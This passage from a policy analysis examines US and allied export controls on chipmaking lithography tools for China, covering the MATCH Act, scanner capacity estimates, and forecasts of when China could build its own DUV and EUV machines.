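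For comparison, the House Select Committee on the CCP cites an estimate that American companies would make and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Many were Nvidia Blackwell chips with two to four times the performance of a 910C. The table counts each American chip as two 910Cs and allows for packaging losses.

| Goal | Working dies per year | Wafers per year | Scanners needed |
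|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 target | 1.6 million | 100,000 | 8 |
| A tenth of US output in 2025 | 7.5 million | 470,000 | 39 |
| All of US output in 2025 | 75 million | 4.7 million | 390 |

@lithos_graphein cites an estimate that China has 350 immersion scanners in operation. Eight scanners is a tiny part of that fleet, even if fabs actually need several times that many because they can't spread the work so evenly. Most of the fleet prints memory and older logic, but the government could move some scanners to AI chips if it considered those chips important enough. A ban on new sales would therefore have done little to reduce China's output of AI chips in 2026.

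Memory is likely to run short first. According to one analysis the committee cites, production would drop to around 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory remains scarce. That is half the number Huawei's target implies, and more scanners would not make up the difference.

CNAS has a better argument in the bottom row. To match American output through quantity alone, China would need more immersion scanners than it is thought to have, and American output has grown since 2025. Higher yields would reduce the number needed, but China would still need many more scanners to keep making memory and ordinary chips as well. Stopping sales now would limit how far China could expand by the end of the decade, unless Chinese toolmakers could make up the shortfall.

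### What would happen if ASML stopped servicing the tools

A sales ban doesn't affect the existing fleet, so the proposal to end maintenance matters more in the short run. CNAS expects that ending maintenance would "significantly degrade" the fleet in a year, and says the tools could last as long as 30 years with continued service. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the ban, expects a slower decline, saying Huawei's fleet could become obsolete "within a few years."

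CNAS doesn't explain how it gets from a six-month service interval to serious damage within a year. Missing two services would probably affect the most demanding work first. A scanner that had drifted slightly might be useless for multipatterning at 7 nm but still print 28 nm chips well enough. In that case, ending service would hurt production of AI chips more than production of ordinary chips, which is what CNAS wants.

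China has ways to limit the damage. If advanced chips need only a few dozen scanners, fabs can take parts from the rest to keep the best ones running. Secondhand parts are also for sale, and Potkin found auctions of older ASML equipment in China as recently as October 2025. The Shenzhen project has about 100 recent graduates taking apart and reassembling components from both DUV and EUV machines. Learning how each part works helps with repairing old tools and designing new ones, but CNAS argues that the two tasks would compete for China's few experienced lithography engineers.

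Experience with other tools suggests that losing the manufacturer's support doesn't quickly shut down a fab. American companies and citizens already need a license to service equipment at restricted Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, yet SMIC still developed N+3, its improved 7 nm process. This is weak evidence about scanners, because they are harder to maintain than most other equipment and ASML could still service them.

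The committee recommended a license requirement for lithography service rather than a complete ban. It suggested that officials could approve work needed to protect the integrity of controlled equipment, such as some lithography machines. It also noted that ASML has a repair center in Beijing, so a service ban would have to cover local staff and spare parts as well as engineers flying in from the Netherlands.

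### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would put most of these ideas into law. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes a country-wide ban on selling or servicing "chokepoint" tools, including immersion DUV machines. All plants run by five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, would lose foreign equipment and technical support. Allies would have 150 days to show progress before the Commerce Department acted on its own. Lawmakers later dropped a blanket ban on etching tools that work at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

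In June 2026 the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives allies 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible 60-day extension. If they miss the deadline, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to their equipment. CNAS wanted to keep that step as a last resort, but the amendment would make it automatic.

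The June text also exempts existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate. It requires a license for servicing, defined broadly to include remote help, software updates and training. The Senate bill introduced in April paired the service license with an explicit policy of denial. The June text is less direct, but officials would have to certify that they review service applications by the same strict standard as exports.

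The act was not law at the start of December 2026. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October. In late November, the Chinese news report *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (凤凰网, 2026) described a plan to attach the act to the defense legislation and said Congress was still negotiating its terms.

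Dutch opposition has hardened in the meantime. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that the government called the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners. In early December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that members of parliament had warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect. The same outlet said a crucial vote in Congress was approaching.

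The June text would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it at the end of 2026, the controls on allied equipment would be due by late October 2027 and would lapse at the end of 2031. CNAS reads the Reuters report to mean that China could have a commercially viable EUV machine by then. If 2030 is instead when China makes its first working chips with EUV, the controls would probably lapse while Chinese fabs still depended on DUV.

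## How soon China could build its own tools, and whether controls hasten it

Two forecasts published in 2026 put Chinese EUV well past 2031, when the MATCH Act's controls would lapse. In June, AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and its partner publication The Substrate forecast large-scale use of Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s or later, and of good immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s. In September, TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reported that analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect high-volume production of Chinese immersion tools within two to five years and consider EUV tools unlikely within ten.

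The two forecasts differ more on DUV than on EUV, partly because they date different DUV milestones. Now Finance's *半導體丨瑞銀:中國光刻技術十年內難媲美艾司摩爾頂尖設備* shows that UBS forecasts when China will be able to mass-produce the machines, while AI Futures Project forecasts when factories will use them at scale for 7 nm chips. ASML shipped its first immersion tool in 2004 but did not ship its 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di until 2015. Similarly, a Chinese firm could be building dozens of immersion machines in 2029 and still be years away from one that SMIC would trust to make AI chips.

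The table sets these forecasts beside the think tanks' assumptions. It also includes a prediction that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis made in March 2026.

| Source | What it dates | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, March 2025 | How long SMIC stays at 7 nm or a flawed 5 nm | no date | "many years" |
| CNAS, December 2025 | Commercial viability | no date | 2030 at the earliest |
| Patel, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV tools, "pre-commercial" EUV tools | by 2030 | by 2030 |
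| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use, at 7 nm for DUV and 5 nm for EUV | 2032–2038 | 2037–2044 |
| UBS, September 2026 | Mass production of DUV tools, a viable alternative to ASML's EUV | 2028–2031 | after 2036 |

Patel's EUV date is compatible with both 2026 forecasts because it is only for a pre-commercial tool. CNAS's date is harder to reconcile with them because, although it is only a lower limit, it falls seven years before the earliest EUV date from AI Futures Project.

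Dates also shift as news outlets repeat them. The headline of TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* changes the UBS horizon from 2036 to 2030. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) reports a Chinese goal of beginning mass production by 2028, whereas Reuters reports that the government wants the first working chips that year.

### Dates from ASML's history

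AI Futures Project used two methods to estimate when China could build its own tools. The first starts with the year China began work on a technology and adds the time the world's chip industry took to go from first work to commercial use. The second identifies the old ASML machine most similar to China's best current one and adds the time ASML needed from there.

| Method | Starting point in China | Years to add | Result |
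|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry | 2002, founding of SMEE | 30 (first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm in 2018) | 2032 |
| DUV, industry | 2011, SMEE's first DUV tool, an early non-immersion type | 27 (ASML's first such tool in 1991 to 2018) | 2038 |
| DUV, product | 2025 prototype, comparable to ASML's tools of 2007 | 8 (to the NXT:1980Di in 2015) | 2033 |
| DUV, product | the same prototype | 11 (to TSMC's 7 nm in 2018) | 2036 |
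| EUV, industry | 2015, Made in China 2025 plan | 23 (industry consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm in 2020) | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 2021, start of serious commercial work | 23 | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 2025 prototype, comparable to a 2008 demonstration tool | 12 (to 2020) | 2037 |
| EUV, product | 2025 prototype, comparable to a 2006 demonstration tool | 14 (to 2020) | 2039 |

The DUV prototype came from Yuliangsheng, a toolmaker with ties to Huawei. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm machines.

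These ranges understate the uncertainty because all eight calculations vary only the start and finish and assume that China moves at the pace of ASML and its industry. If Chinese engineers needed only half as long, the product method would give about 2029 to 2031 for DUV and 2031 or 2032 for EUV. Their speed affects the estimate much more than whether the Shenzhen prototype resembles a machine from 2006 or 2008.

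AI Futures Project treats its dates as a starting point and lists reasons China might succeed sooner. Chinese engineers can skip ASML's dead ends, such as the liquid xenon it tried in its light source before turning to tin. They can also draw on former ASML employees and salvaged parts. The third phase of China's main state chip fund has $48 billion to spend, with lithography among its stated targets. Demand is also stronger, since ASML's first EUV customers wanted tens of machines a year, while Chinese firms might want more than a hundred. AI could help too, because an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. AI Futures Project considers AI's effect a large source of uncertainty and doesn't quantify it.

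The main reason to expect a longer wait is China's supply chain. ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both world leaders before EUV. Many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research projects and have little commercial experience. Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings even for DUV, and a machine that depends on Japanese coatings is still exposed to export controls.

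UBS analysts studied patents for light sources and lasers and concluded that China is about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV tools. At ASML's pace, China would mass-produce them in about 2041, in the middle of the range from AI Futures Project. Although their methods differ, both forecasts measure China against ASML, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. The patent comparison also leaves out optics, the Shenzhen prototype's worst problem.

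### Chinese immersion tools reach the factories

The best evidence of progress in 2026 concerns DUV. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a version of the Reuters story from July, names the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The claim of mass production comes from a single anonymous source, who also said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's.

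The planned output is small for "mass production." The Information, a technology news outlet, reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT among the buyers. By comparison, AEI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion systems from ASML in 2024. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that the program was moving into factory testing.

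Even a small number of Chinese machines could matter. If 25 of them performed as well as ASML's, each making 1.2 million exposures a year at 100 exposures per wafer, they could print 25,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, more than SMIC was making at the start of 2025. Nothing reported so far suggests they perform that well. But even machines that never print a 7 nm layer could help, because a fab could use them for 28 nm chips or for the coarser layers of advanced chips and keep its ASML scanners for the finest layers. This could happen years before China has its own 7 nm-capable machine, and neither 2026 forecast estimates when.

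Past announcements are a reason for caution. SMEE said in 2023 that it would start delivering a 28 nm machine, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, but by mid-2026 AI Futures Project could find little evidence of the tool beyond statements and rumors. SMEE built a prototype of its 90 nm tool in 2011 but has sold almost none. Aishengna's machines have at least gone to customers, and whether SMIC orders more after testing them will be much better evidence than another announcement.

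### The EUV claims of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a blog post by research interns Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin, called EUV systems "firmly out of reach" for China. Reuters reported the Shenzhen prototype a few months later. The phrase now looks too strong for a machine that makes EUV light, though it still holds for one that makes chips in volume. Wentz and Lin had good reason for general doubt, because local governments, universities and firms exaggerate their progress to win recognition and money from Beijing. But that reason applies best to projects that seek publicity, and the Shenzhen project was secret and Aishengna has no website.

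It applies better to Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup that showed a prototype EUV light source in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported an output of just over 15 watts and 90 percent Chinese-made components. The company expects to commercialize the light source in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, named power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Low power slows printing because each exposure needs a certain amount of light.

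If Langdao keeps to its schedule, it would have a light source by 2029 to 2031, but China would still need the mirrors, masks and vacuum system. TrendForce (2025) estimated that each of the main EUV subsystems took about ten years to approach readiness for volume production. Teams can develop the subsystems in parallel, so the date of a complete tool depends on the slowest one.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Star in April that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a system for volume manufacturing within a decade. He was unimpressed by the Langdao announcement, and Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes him as saying that such news may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

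The US commerce secretary suspects that an ASML EUV machine is operating in China, but the claim is disputed and unproven. If true, it would matter more than any of these prototypes, because Chinese engineers would have a working example of the optics they have struggled to make, though they would still have to learn to manufacture them.

### The argument that controls created customers

Allen wrote in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers were held back because few fabs wanted a machine worse than the foreign one. In *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS's Renewing American Innovation program argue that export controls have removed this obstacle. They write that years of state support had created little demand for Chinese equipment, but that once chipmakers feared losing their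 foreign suppliers, they bought worse Chinese tools as insurance. This gave Chinese toolmakers reliable customers and the factory experience they needed to improve.

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell rely mainly on market share as evidence. Before the controls tightened, Chinese firms had 10 to 15 percent of China's market for chipmaking equipment. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, beating the government's target of 30 percent. In etching and thin-film deposition, it reached 40 percent. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell conclude that any short-term advantage from the controls "may be just that."

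The three had viewed equipment controls more favorably a year earlier. CSIS's 2025 paper *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* calls chip controls in general "at best a short-term palliative" and recommends much more public money for American chip research. But it describes restrictions on chipmaking equipment as potentially effective, because the machines are heavy, sell in small numbers and are hard to install and maintain. All of this is especially true of lithography tools.

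### Allen's answer

Allen had responded to an earlier form of the argument in November 2024, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. He pointed out that China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before the United States restricted it. A government roadmap from September 2015 set these targets:

- Chinese firms to supply half of the lithography machines for 90 nm chips before 2020
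- Chinese firms to supply 30 percent of equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips before 2025
- domestic production of immersion DUV machines before 2025
- domestic production of EUV machines before 2030

The study doesn't mention the earlier EUV date of 2023, which Allen had once cited from a 2015 roadmap. If Aishengna's first deliveries count as production, China missed the immersion target by about a year and a half.

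Allen also collected research spending figures for the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending had grown very fast since 2015, but it grew somewhat more slowly after 2021. If controls had simply set off a boom, growth should have sped up. Some of China's greatest successes also came in industries without controls. The United States never restricted equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers that now also serve its Chinese competitors.

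Allen suggests that the early controls, from 2018 to 2020, made China more eager to replace foreign tools but left Chinese toolmakers free to buy foreign parts and advice. The 2022 and 2023 controls took away much of that help when Chinese firms were already investing nearly as much as they could absorb. He calls this explanation plausible but says the data can't prove it. CNAS similarly argues that its proposed limits will slow Beijing's progress without changing its aim.

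### Testing both sides

Allen's evidence is strongest on what the Chinese government wanted, which his critics don't dispute. They also call the drive for self-reliance "long-standing." Their argument is about the chipmakers, which ignored the government's wishes for years, and one of Allen's own examples supports it. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, an effort that occupied more than 800 people full time at the company and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC then. It acted because it had seen Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, in 2018.

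If fear of future controls is enough to make a company switch suppliers, as the YMTC example suggests, relaxing the current controls would not win back its trust.

Allen's research figures provide little evidence about lithography because they leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't publish such data. The solar comparison is also limited because, as he acknowledges, solar equipment is far simpler. It shows that China can build an industry without the stimulus of export controls, but not how controls affect the development of a technology as difficult as EUV.

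The market-share figures also have problems. For 2023, Allen calculated a Chinese share of 9.6 percent, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15 percent. Both are close to the 10 to 15 percent that Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell give for the period before the controls, so the share had barely moved a year after the October 2022 rules. Reaching 25 percent in 2024 would require a jump of 10 to 15 points in one year. Different definitions may explain part of that jump.

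Chinese toolmakers' share can also rise because foreign sales fall. Chinese fabs stockpiled foreign tools in 2023 and 2024, which would have temporarily lowered the Chinese share. If Chinese toolmakers had sold as much in 2025 as in 2024, foreign sales would have had to fall 38 percent to lift the Chinese share from 25 to 35 percent. A drop that large seems unlikely, at least in lithography, since China still accounted for 42 percent of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to TNW. Some of the increase therefore probably came from higher sales by Chinese toolmakers.

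Most of it came in other kinds of equipment, however, and Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell say the gains probably reflect sales to older production lines. But if Chinese etching and deposition tools become good enough for 7 nm, they will ease the equipment shortage Allen found at SMIC in late 2024, though they won't bring a Chinese scanner any closer.

Neither side can observe how China would have acted without export controls, and the timing of the DUV effort fits both accounts. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, seven months after the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached their understanding and a month before the Dutch license requirement took effect. It could have been set up to replace imports that were about to become scarce, or to meet, belatedly, a target from 2015.

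Critics argue that controls hasten China's efforts to build its own tools, and this effect would be strongest under a ban on all immersion tools. AI Futures Project notes that a Chinese fab that can get an ASML machine is still better off using it, so a ban would push fabs toward Aishengna. Analysts quoted in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) think ASML's dominance is safe from Chinese competition unless the United States intervenes.

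Yet a ban could speed up China's development of its own tools and still leave it with fewer scanners for years. Suppose China would otherwise import 60 immersion scanners a year, and a ban from the start of 2027 leads Chinese toolmakers to produce 60 equally good machines a year starting in 2031 instead of 2034. By the end of 2033, China would have added 180 scanners under the ban and 420 without it. This invented example leaves out what Chinese toolmakers would gain from three extra years of experience, including the chance to expand faster and depend less on foreign service.
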